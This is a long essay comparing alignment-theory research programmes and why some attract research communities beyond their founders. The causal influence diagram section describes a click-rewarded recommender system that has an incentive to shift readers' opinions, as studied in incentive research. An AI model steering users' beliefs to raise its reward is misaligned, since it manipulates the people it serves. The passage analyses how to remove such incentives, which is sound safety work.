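Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in a September 2018 essay. Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for fitness, because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo thought that people drawn to agent foundations expect intelligence to be like momentum, and so look for a simple, powerful theory of it or an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo expected it to be more like fitness,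 since human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, people still disagree about what exactly the disagreement is.

Ngo meant the essay to explain this position more than to prove it, and added in a later exchange that a concept can be useful in ordinary cases but make no sense in extreme ones. We can ask which of two animals is fitter, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything. If "perfect rationality" is similar, people who study ideal agents may be studying a concept that makes no sense.

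Demski replied that the research doesn't depend on intelligence being like momentum. Fitness is hard to calculate, but biologists still needed the theory of evolution, and they built on it with theories such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski also objected that logical induction is about how a limited reasoner improves, so it already moves away from the perfect reasoner Ngo had in mind.

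Kosoy compared science to a tower with fundamental physics at the bottom and subjects with less exact models, such as biology and economics, higher up. Aircraft engineers can ignore particle physics because the usual dangers, such as metal fatigue or lightning, belong to higher floors. She argued that AI engineers will need the general theory because the danger from AI comes from the bottom floor. It arises whenever a powerful optimiser pursues a slightly wrong measure of what people want, whatever hardware it runs on.

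Another commenter put the disagreement more precisely. When a programmer writes "x + y" in Python, the answer is almost always right, so the programmer doesn't have to think about how the machine adds. People can build a search engine from many layers of such concepts because nobody has to learn all the exceptions in the layers below. If a project has ten layers that fail independently and each holds 99% of the time, all ten hold about 90% of the time, but if each holds only 80% of the time, that falls to about 11%.

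A rough theory can still help with questions close to it. For example, doctors can use the theory of evolution to predict that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. But the commenter doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be exact enough to support many layers, and Demski agreed that this described their disagreement well.

If the commenter is right, the frameworks themselves could make newcomers depend on the founder. Newcomers can use an exact concept once they learn its definition, but to use a rough one they also need to know where it fails, and at first only the founder knows that. They would keep needing the founder's help however good the textbook was, and to outsiders this would look like a shortage of mentors.

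Ngo has since changed position. In a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations*, Ngo reported holding a view very close to the realism of the 2018 essay, and wanted researchers to treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. More recently, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo called the principles of agency "scale-free", meaning that evidence from economics and politics could improve technical work on alignment. Altair counts Ngo among the people who do agent foundations, but Ngo's idea isn't one of the eight frameworks. So even someone persuaded to look for a general theory may prefer to start from a new idea.

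Doubts like the ones Ngo used to have could explain why most AI researchers ignore the whole area. They do much less to explain why researchers already in it, who have committed their careers to the belief that there is something to find, still rarely work on one another's frameworks.

### Is it old mathematics?

Cole Wyeth's experience shows how easily a theorist can repeat known work. Wyeth was working with Hutter on AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Wyeth wanted to know how an agent with such beliefs should value its future.

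Suppose the agent has 3 points and one step left. It gives a 50% chance to a reward of 2 and a 30% chance to a reward of 0, and the other 20% is missing. There are two ways to read the gap:

- The agent's experience might end there. It then keeps its 3 points, and its expected total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.
- The agent might just have no prediction. If it assumes the worst, it expects a reward of 0 in the missing cases, and the total is again 4.

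The two readings agree only because 0 is the lowest possible reward. If the agent could also lose a point, the worst case would bring the second total down to 3.8.

Wyeth spent months developing a new kind of integral for this problem. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, it turned out to be the Choquet integral, a known tool of imprecise probability. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025), Wyeth reports having re-proved some results that were about 70 years old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), models of this type have "a long pedigree".

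Wyeth was describing a personal mishap and did not accuse Kosoy and Appel of the same thing. The accusation wouldn't fit them well, since they open their introduction by explaining that infra-Bayesianism "builds on" imprecise probability, and they see their main contribution as joining imprecise probability to a theory of learning.

Kosoy gave a sceptical reader an example of what infra-Bayesianism adds. A standard reinforcement learning agent can fail to learn the best behaviour in repeated games like Newcomb's problem, where someone predicts its choices. She said an infra-Bayesian agent provably learns it, as long as the game doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that can never arise. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper on updating has no such result, so someone designing a learning agent has a use for the framework that an economist may not.

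Rediscovery also has benefits. Once Wyeth recognised the integral, it helped to explain a puzzle about AIXI's method of prediction. Suppose a sequence mixes predictable bits with bits that follow no pattern the method can learn. If we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the method can learn the predictable bits, but without rescaling it can fail. This makes sense if the missing probability is a gap in the predictions rather than a chance that the world ends.

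Overlap with an older subject should make a framework easier to take up, because specialists in that subject already know much of it, but it may also leave them with little reason to learn the rest. That could well be why infra-Bayesianism has attracted few people from imprecise probability. It isn't evidence about logical induction or Cartesian frames, so the claim that a framework itself limits its adoption has to be proved separately for each one.

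### Can anyone check the theories?

Altair's *Agent foundations* gives several reasons for not running experiments. The powerful agents Altair wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. Altair also thought that existing AI models didn't show the relevant behaviour, though this was more plausible in August 2025 than it is now. The last reason is that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without discovering transistors, and that researchers today already have enough experience of agents to work out a theory of them.

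The long reply came from an anonymous reader who does not work on AI safety. The reader argued that for every simple model that captures something complicated, vastly more look just as elegant and fail, but people remember only the mathematics that later proved useful. Researchers can also test their theories of agency on humans and current AI models. If a theory does not help explain either, the reader saw no reason to trust it about future systems. The reader added that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition.

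The commenter aysja answered with a list of ideas that began largely as thought or mathematics, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja also did not think a low success rate ruled out the approach, since most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them and threw out the bad versions. Altair agreed that a theory must eventually be tested against reality, and wanted one that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after more than three years of work, Altair had no theory developed enough to test.

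The argument about Turing is the most useful part of the exchange. Altair had written that Turing developed the theory of computability so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing wanted to solve a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. Altair admitted not being very confident about the history.

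The correction supports Altair's view that important theory can come without experiments, or even a practical aim. But it also helps the other side, because Turing was answering a question that another mathematician had already made precise, so other people could see that he had answered it. A theorist of agents usually has to choose the question as well. A proof shows that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe agents. An outsider choosing between eight frameworks has little to judge them by except such proofs and the founders' reputations.

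Mateusz Bagiński came to think that pen-and-paper proofs might be enough to understand agents. But he thought it equally possible that agents are more like the subjects of complex systems research, where theorists often start from a surprising observation. For example, biologists knew about Kleiber's law, which describes how animals' energy use grows with their size, before theorists derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body. If agents are like this, theorists who don't look at real ones may never learn what needs explaining.

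Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists can't test at the energies they can reach. But string theory has had a large research community for decades, which makes a lack of tests a weaker explanation for founder dependence. Physicists could at least require string theory to agree with everything they had already measured, while theorists of agents have no comparable body of measurements. There has been some experimental work on theories of agents, including Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent. Wyeth also used the theory behind AIXI to predict that language models would do fairly well at its ideal form of prediction without extra training. Wyeth reports that they apparently do, but called this evidence very loose.

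### How to tell rejection from ignorance

People who never understood a framework can't have rejected its results on their merits. People who mastered it and then left may have. The difference is hard to see from the number of researchers alone, as these invented figures for 200 able readers show:

| | Readers who understand | Share of those who join | Researchers gained | Gained if everyone understood |
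|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ignorance | 10 | 20% | 2 | 40 |
| Mostly rejection | 100 | 2% | 2 | 4 |

Each framework has two new researchers, and each would have four if a better textbook doubled the number of people who understood it. To tell the cases apart, we have to find the people who understood the frameworks and ask what they did next.

Few people understand infra-Bayesianism well enough to judge it. Even Demski couldn't apply the theory with confidence, and Kosoy reportedly said around early 2023 that only three people in the world fully understood the original posts. Most readers who stayed away in those years therefore can't have done so because of a considered judgement of the whole theory.

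The best-documented exception is David Matolcsi, who came from pure mathematics, spent about three and a half months in Kosoy's group at MATS, and left with a detailed case against continuing. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) shows how much of the theory Matolcsi had learned. It begins with the failure that infra-Bayesianism is supposed to prevent. In its example, an agent whose hypotheses all treat its observations as random draws takes a bad action for as long as it sees a perfect alternation of 0s and 1s, then switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks.

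If the observations are fair coin flips, this agent takes the bad action only about twice on average, so by the usual standard it has learned well. But if they alternate, it takes the bad action forever. Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were still "pretty weak", though the theory might be bringing a solution closer.

In the less technical review published the same day, Matolcsi went further and doubted that any ideal theory would describe the first dangerous AI systems well enough to help. Napoleon had goals and beliefs, Matolcsi argued, but knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would not have helped a British general predict his movements. Matolcsi expected early powerful AI, like Napoleon, to be a jumble of shortcuts.

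Matolcsi also objected to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent in infra-Bayesian physicalism can't assign negative value to a computation. Such an agent would accept a deal that tortured people for ages and gave it an ice cream, because the ice cream is worth something and the torture can't count against the deal. The best answer Matolcsi had heard from Kosoy was that space in the universe is probably limited, so a region of suffering would take the place of something good. Matolcsi wasn't satisfied and considered infra-Bayesian physicalism a failure, but praised how it handled Newcomb's problem and how much two people had produced in a few years.

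Matolcsi had done the work and rejected the theory on its merits. But he also admitted he chose it mainly because it was the most mathematical one available, and he thought many other newcomers did the same. In his review, he advised them to pick a problem, try to build their own framework, and read Kosoy's only after getting stuck or finding something. Anyone who follows this advice may become another founder, so judging one theory on its merits can also add to the social pattern. LessWrong readers liked the review about as much as the theory's introduction, giving it 109 points to the introduction's 111.

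Others learned the theory and stayed, including Szucs, who went on to help teach newcomers. There are too few people in either group to estimate what share of those who understand infra-Bayesianism reject it.

One participant in a discussion about grants thought that understanding the existing frameworks often leads people to leave all of them. They thought the research so far contains much more unnecessary material than necessary, and that people who keep asking why a question matters usually move on to harder, more central problems. If so, the best students may be the first to leave. Another participant reported that whenever they tried to use research they thought they understood, they found they hadn't understood it deeply enough. So some people who seem to have mastered a framework before rejecting it may not have done so.

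Someone can also reasonably reject a theory's starting point without learning the rest. Wyeth doesn't understand Kosoy's notation very well, but sees no philosophical reason why an uncertain agent should assume the worst. The sceptical reader who argued with Kosoy about Newcomb's problem thought the "Nirvana" rule just returned the answer its designers had put in. Kosoy answered that newer versions of the theory no longer need the rule, but the reader decided that they disagreed too much about fundamentals for a deep study of the theory to be worthwhile. Better teaching would probably not have changed either person's mind.

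People may also stop working on a theory for reasons unrelated to its merits. MIRI's leaders, for example, mainly blamed a shortage of time. A researcher without a salary might call the same theory unpromising when they actually left because they couldn't afford rent.

If the flaw that critics complained about was what kept people away, some of them should come back when a founder or colleague fixes it. Marcus Ogren's version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which lets an agent count some things as worse than nothing, is one test of this. LessWrong lists the post with 43 points and no comments. Probably few people outside Kosoy's circle were waiting for that fix, and perhaps few were still following the theory closely enough to judge it.

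## Agent and learning theories that did gain research communities

Researchers who lose interest in one theory of agents can turn to others, some of which have research communities that extend well beyond their founders. Five of these matter to alignment: singular learning theory, computational mechanics, universal artificial intelligence (the theory around AIXI), causal influence diagrams and active inference.

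Singular learning theory is the most useful comparison, though it is a theory of learning rather than of agents. It reached alignment through the same forums, podcasts and small grants as the eight frameworks. It is also hard, and several people at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, said they had read the online material and found it too difficult. But by then the theory had software, paid jobs and a steady output of experiments.

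### Counting the parameters that work

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameters with a low loss, a measure of how badly the network fits its data. Many settings of the parameters give the same function. If the output is *a* × *b* × *x*, for example, doubling *a* and halving *b* changes nothing. Classical statistics assumes that each setting gives a different function, and statisticians call models that break this assumption singular. According to the online notes *Singular Learning Theory*, the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing a theory of singular models in the late 1990s and brought it together in a 2009 monograph.

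The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain it by counting the parameters that are nearly as good as the best ones. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the allowed error ε shrinks, so does the volume, and λ is the rate at which it does so:

V(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ

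for some constant *c*. In some models the formula also needs a logarithmic factor.

In a model with one parameter, *w*, and loss *w*², the settings with loss below ε form an interval from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Error allowed | Length of the good range, loss *w*² | Length of the good range, loss *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
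| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the allowed error falls by a factor of 100, the range of allowed *w* shrinks by a factor of 10 for *w*² and by only about 3.2 for *w*⁴. A flatter valley has more room for good parameters, so picking one out takes less information. Halving an already small error takes λ more bits of information, which is why λ works as a measure of complexity.

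In a classical model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2, but in a singular model it can be much lower. For example, with two parameters, a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂² gives the classical value of 1, while a loss of *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ gives 1/4, which is less than the 1/2 for a classical model with one parameter.

Watanabe proved that λ affects what a Bayesian learner prefers. After *n* examples, each region of good parameters has a cost of roughly

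*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

and the learner favours the region with the lowest cost. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. After 10,000 examples the simple solution costs about 1,146 and the complicated one about 1,461, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 100,000 examples the costs are about 11,058 and 10,576, and the preference has reversed. The switch comes at about 49,000 examples. Researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

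Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian updating, though, so only experiments could show whether real networks behave like this.

### An estimator that newcomers can run

Calculating λ exactly takes algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Furman and Lau reported in 2024 that nobody had done it for any deep nonlinear network. Watanabe had shown in 2013 that random sampling could estimate λ instead. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method to large networks and defined a local λ for the region around one trained network.

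Their estimator starts at the trained parameters, shakes them in a controlled way and measures how much the loss rises:

estimate of λ = *n*β × (average loss while shaking − loss at the start), with β = 1/ln *n*.

The one-parameter cases show why this works. The method samples each value of *w* with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β × loss). The average loss is then 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴. Multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2 and 1/4, the values found above.

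The shaking is a form of ordinary training in which the program takes small steps downhill on random batches of data, adds noise to each step and pulls the parameters gently back towards the start. Anyone who can train a network can run it. Lau and colleagues included pseudocode and a guide to choosing the settings, and Timaeus, a non-profit that two of them worked for, released a free Python package called devinterp. The method also takes modest computing time. For the small networks in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), estimating λ took about an hour per training run on one of Google's AI chips.

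Using small batches makes the estimator fast but removes the mathematical guarantee that its results are unbiased. Furman and Lau tested it on deep linear networks, for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact values. The estimates matched Aoyagi's values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also tried it on an image classifier. Training with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum lowered λ and raised accuracy on new images. This held even where the training loss fell to nearly zero in every case, so the difference appeared in λ but not in the training loss.

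A newcomer can still get inaccurate estimates from the estimator. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that when the true value is unknown, it can be hard to tell whether the sampler has converged, and it can take a lot of work to find good settings. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark that measures how well samplers recover λ.

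Some early users questioned the definition itself. In a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob applied the estimator to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). They argued that the exact λ, with ε going to zero, is informative only for idealised networks, because any randomness in a real network destroys the perfect symmetries. They thought people should read the estimates as measurements at a finite level of detail. Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne, where much of the work on the estimator took place, welcomed the project as evidence for phase transitions.

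Two people used the tool for a short project and produced results and an objection to the definition. Founder-dependent frameworks rarely get this sort of challenge. Infra-Bayesianism, for example, had no working agent to experiment on for nearly six years.

### From Watanabe to Timaeus

Watanabe's theory had contributors long before anyone in alignment noticed it. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* lists exact values of λ for mixture models (2003), three-layer networks and Bayesian networks (both 2005), restricted Boltzmann machines (2013), and, more recently, deep linear networks and factor analysis. A mathematician could choose a type of model and work out its λ without asking Watanabe what he had in mind, and others could check the calculation. Statisticians had also used the theory to choose between models of real data.

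Murfet was an algebraic geometer with connections to string theory who followed deep learning out of interest. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Embryology of AI*, Murfet recalls that deep learning was unrelated to work until he came across Watanabe's papers. He was surprised that a deep part of algebraic geometry was central to Bayesian statistics. AI safety became part of the work only a few years later.

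By then Murfet had students working on the theory. *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics* (Waring, 2021), a master's thesis Murfet supervised, applied it to programs on a Turing machine's tape. A mathematics department could award a degree for this mathematics whatever its examiners thought about AI risk.

The theory spread through alignment in 2023, helped by *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023), a series of forum posts that explained Watanabe's main theorem with small examples. On the AI Alignment Forum, the introduction has 29 points and the third post has 14. Readers seem to have dropped away as they did with infra-Bayesianism, so how well the explanations were received probably doesn't account for the difference between the two theories' research communities.

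In the same year, people interested in the theory met in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford. That October, Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had been through MATS, set up Timaeus with Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to pursue an agenda that Murfet had established. Timaeus started with a modest $142,000 grant from donors on Manifund, the website where Kosoy later sought funding for a third researcher and raised nothing. The Timaeus grant was almost exactly the size of the one the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for CORAL in 2025.

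Timaeus did start with more people it didn't have to pay. Its announcement named nine collaborators, including a statistician at Melbourne, a mathematician in Amsterdam and a neuroscientist at Brown. According to its *First Four Months*, the first papers came from its own staff, independent researchers and a Melbourne group that included two doctoral students.

Timaeus also said publicly what might go wrong. The strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody could yet tell how common phase transitions are in training, or whether they are a good target for alignment. In its first progress report, Timaeus added that it had been unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities at a useful scale. Experiments could settle these doubts, and within about sixteen months they had settled some of them.

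Small language models learned in stages, and estimates of λ could show the boundaries between stages even where they weren't visible in the loss curve. In another experiment, networks learned to solve regression problems from examples. When trained on an intermediate number of tasks, they first found a general method and later switched to one specialised for those tasks, which had a lower loss but a higher λ. This is the same tradeoff as in the two-solution example above. With many tasks, the specialised method became too complicated and the networks kept the general one. Timaeus reported in February 2025 that it had run its tools on models with billions of parameters and that a few hundred samples were often enough.

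Murfet has since lowered expectations about phase transitions. In the podcast interview, he said they appear clearly in small systems, but nobody really expects to see hundreds of clean steps in a large model's loss curve.

Timaeus attracted more funding after its early results. It grew from four people to eight by early 2025 and had about $2.5 million for that year, roughly 17 times its first budget. It then advertised four full-time jobs at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. Applicants needed some familiarity with its research but not deep knowledge of the theory, so they could be paid while learning it. People who wanted to work on infra-Bayesianism usually had to learn the theory before looking for funding.

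In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and a colleague from Timaeus helped found Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

The new organisation has already used AI to work on the theory's foundations. Watanabe's proofs rely on a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, which shows how to smooth out the singular points of a shape. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how a Resolution researcher wrote a 112-page plan and had AI agents turn the theorem and its proof into code that a computer can check. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

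### Who uses the theory now

Some recent work still comes from Murfet's circle. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from λ and related measurements and ask how to choose training data that gives a network a desired internal structure. Other researchers use λ for their own questions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) uses it to study how ordinary training moves through the space of parameters, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later learns the general rule.

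The older mathematical work has also continued. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends a line of results by Aoyagi and Watanabe. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks whose outputs are polynomials. Graziani proves that at some of these networks' singular points, λ is half the number of parameters left after removing the network's symmetries, although one would expect it to drop there.

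These writers work on different questions with different tools, and several do not depend on Murfet or Hoogland. Some may have ties to Timaeus, and the community is small, producing a few papers a year.

The theory's benefit to safety is much less certain than its growth. In early 2025, Timaeus hoped to show concrete safety improvements for leading AI models within 6 to 12 months. In June 2026, Resolution wrote that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory, which would include Timaeus, had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

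### Computational mechanics

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced computational mechanics in 1989. It concerns what an observer has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that comes next, since a predictor gains nothing by telling them apart.

Suppose a source emits 0s and 1s and never emits two 0s in a row. After a 1, both symbols are equally likely, and after a 0 the next symbol is always 1. A predictor needs only the last symbol, so the source has two causal states. It spends two thirds of its time in one and one third in the other, and remembering which takes about 0.92 bits on average. Crutchfield calls this the statistical complexity of the source.

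Physicists applied computational mechanics to chaotic systems, crystals and other subjects for decades before alignment researchers began using it. Crutchfield taught it at the University of California, Davis, and some of his students and collaborators found posts elsewhere. One former student, Paul Riechers, founded the research group Simplex with the neuroscientist Adam Shai.

In their best-known experiment, published in 2024 with Gietelink Oldenziel and others, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the output of a source with three hidden states. An ideal predictor's beliefs about the three states can be plotted as points in a triangle. Across different sequences, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that the network's internal activity would contain the same pattern,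 and they found it with a simple linear map. Readers could see the result in a picture without accepting a new philosophy of agency, and a student could repeat the experiment with a different source.

Simplex then had questions that other people could work on, such as whether the same geometry appears in networks trained on ordinary text. In June 2026, Resolution described Simplex as one of the theory organisations scaling up.

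### AIXI's books and students

Universal artificial intelligence is closer in subject to the eight frameworks, and Embedded Agency criticised its AIXI model in particular. Marcus Hutter published AIXI in 2000 and a book on it, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005. He combined established subjects, mainly algorithmic information theory, Bayesian prediction and sequential decision theory, so specialists already knew much of the notation.

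AIXI is impossible to compute, but in 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation that learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Since 2006 Hutter has also offered money to people who can compress a fixed extract of Wikipedia further than anyone before. The prize is based on the idea that a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. Contestants can tell whether they have succeeded without asking Hutter, but they can also compete without learning anything about AIXI.

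Hutter also trained doctoral students who criticised the theory. In 2015, he and one of them, Jan Leike, showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. With a bad enough choice, AIXI can refuse to explore because it expects that any departure from a fixed course would leave it with no reward forever. They also showed that one proof of AIXI's optimality is empty, because every policy is optimal in the same sense. By co-writing such criticism, a founder makes it easier for others to change the theory.

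Many of Hutter's students then left the subject. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, Leike led alignment teams at OpenAI and later Anthropic, and Tor Lattimore became an authority on bandit algorithms. They have influenced AI far more than most professors' students do, but mostly through work other than proving theorems about AIXI. In the growth model, Hutter had plenty of recruits but a low *s*.

The theory still attracts researchers. Hutter wrote a more accessible textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Cole Wyeth's work on gaps in AIXI's probabilities belongs to the same tradition.

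### Causal influence diagrams

One of Hutter's students, Tom Everitt, helped start another programme. Decision analysts had drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s to show what a decision-maker knows, chooses and wants. Everitt and colleagues combined these diagrams with Judea Pearl's theory of causality to study what an AI system has an incentive to do.

A diagram has three types of node, for decisions, for outcomes the agent cares about and for everything else. Take a system that recommends articles and gets a reward for clicks. Its choice of articles affects the reader's opinions, and the opinions affect what the reader clicks on. The diagram therefore contains the path

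articles → opinions → clicks.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a diagram with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Here, the system is rewarded for clicks and may have an incentive to change readers' opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted from readers' original opinions, the path and the incentive both disappear.

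A newcomer can learn this rule and apply it to a new design within a day. Specialists can work on harder problems, such as diagrams with several agents. The Causal Incentives Working Group has brought together researchers from DeepMind, Oxford and other universities, and in 2021 some of them released software for drawing and analysing the diagrams. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that does well across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned a causal model of them. Whether an agent needs such a model is also of interest to people who have never thought about alignment.

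The group is fairly small, but most of its members already knew causal inference or could learn it from standard textbooks. Researchers can also submit papers that use causal inference to ordinary AI conferences.

### Active inference

The clearest counterexample to the argument from notation is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the mid-2000s. In it, an organism has a model of how its sensations arise, and both perceives and acts so as to reduce a quantity called free energy:

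free energy = surprise + the gap between the organism's beliefs and the best possible ones.

Surprise here means how improbable the sensations are under the model. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the belief or put on a coat. In the theory, wanting to be warm and expecting to be warm are closely related, which many readers find odd.

Friston's papers are famously difficult, and well-qualified readers have met to work through them and come away confused. His theory still spread into psychiatry, robotics, philosophy and the study of simple organisms. It has had an annual international workshop since 2020. A textbook and a free Python package followed in 2022, and people other than Friston led the work on the package.

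Friston had already created software that brain-imaging laboratories use worldwide, was among the most cited neuroscientists alive, and had a large group at University College London. This record gave readers who could not follow an equation a reason to think that understanding it would be worth the effort, and readers of infra-Bayesianism had no such reason. Neuroscientists could also fit the models to people's choices and brain activity without settling every question about the foundations.

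Outsiders did press those questions. In 2021 Martin Biehl and colleagues showed that some of the key equations did not follow from the stated assumptions. Friston and his co-authors responded, and later versions are more careful about when the results hold. The community corrected its founder in print, though the process was slow and sometimes bad-tempered.

### How the thirteen compare

The table compares these five theories with the eight frameworks. "Independent posts" are paid jobs that the originator doesn't control, and an "academic field" is an established field in which the theory developed. The entries describe the situation before Resolution began hiring in 2026, except for the infra-Bayesian agent, which dates from that year. They are judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

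| Framework | Standard notation | Textbook | Independent posts | Transferable problems | Experiments | Academic field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computational mechanics | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universal artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Causal influence diagrams | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
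| Active inference | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logical induction | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Cartesian frames | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Finite factored sets | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Shard theory | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Heuristic arguments | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
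| Natural latents | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Condensation | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |

Readable notation is a poor predictor of whether a theory gains a research community. Natural latents use ordinary information theory but remain mainly the work of two people, while active inference has a large following despite its reputation for being unreadable. Having a textbook is a somewhat better predictor, but two of the five theories grew without one, and active inference already had a large community when its textbook came out.

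Theories with research communities tend to have independent research positions, problems that outsiders can take up, and experiments. The exceptions include universal artificial intelligence, which has had few experiments and has retained few of the people trained in it. Natural latents are another, with at least one problem that outsiders took up with enthusiasm but almost no research positions for anyone who wanted to continue.

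Having an existing academic field is the only factor that perfectly separates the two groups of theories, and it probably matters because it supplies the other factors. Murfet could supervise students on Watanabe's theory because universities already employed algebraic geometers and gave degrees in the subject. A student of causal influence diagrams who leaves alignment is still an expert in causality, whereas a student of Cartesian frames would find it much harder to explain three years of work to an employer. Theories with an academic field are therefore safer to learn, even for someone who thinks both groups are equally likely to be true.

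Agent theorists are starting to build some of this themselves. Alignment Journal, which is open for submissions, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Murfet and Kosoy sit on its senior editorial board, and Hutter and Christiano are advisers. A journal gives young researchers publications to show hiring committees, but it doesn't create jobs for them.

### Reasons to distrust the comparison

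Marking five of the thirteen rows at random would match the five successful theories only once in 1,287 tries, so coincidence is a smaller worry than two other problems. First, the rows are not independent. Garrabrant contributed to three of the eight frameworks and MIRI funded several, so one cause could account for many of the failures. Second, anyone who fills in such a table already knows which theories succeeded, which makes it easy to see transferable problems wherever many people are working on them.

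The five theories are also a selected group, since alignment researchers noticed them partly because they had already done well elsewhere. Academic fields produce many theories that only their inventors work on, and nobody has counted those. Having an established field also doesn't guarantee that alignment researchers will adopt a theory. Imprecise probability has textbooks, conferences and professors, but it has produced no alignment research group like Timaeus. A fairer test would track every theory proposed for alignment in, say, 2015.

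Age may explain much of why some theories have research communities and others don't. About 25 years passed between Watanabe's first work and the founding of Timaeus, and about 35 between Crutchfield and Young's paper and Simplex's experiment. Infra-Bayesianism is six years old. The early list of exact results suggests that singular learning theory was in roughly the same position when it was not much older. Of the three results from 2003 and 2005, Watanabe co-wrote one, Aoyagi, who also published with Watanabe, led another, and Dmitry Rusakov and Dan Geiger obtained the third. Infra-Bayesianism now has its founders' papers and one substantial result from a separate group. A framework that looks dependent on its founders after six years can therefore still have a community after twenty-five, although we can't tell how many do.

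Newcomers also had to take less on trust, because Timaeus found a new use for an existing theory that already had a book, proved theorems and a known link to neural networks. Murfet and Hoogland had themselves adopted the theory from someone else. The equivalent for infra-Bayesianism would be a statistician discovering Kosoy's papers years from now and building an institute around them.

### Would these communities survive their leaders?

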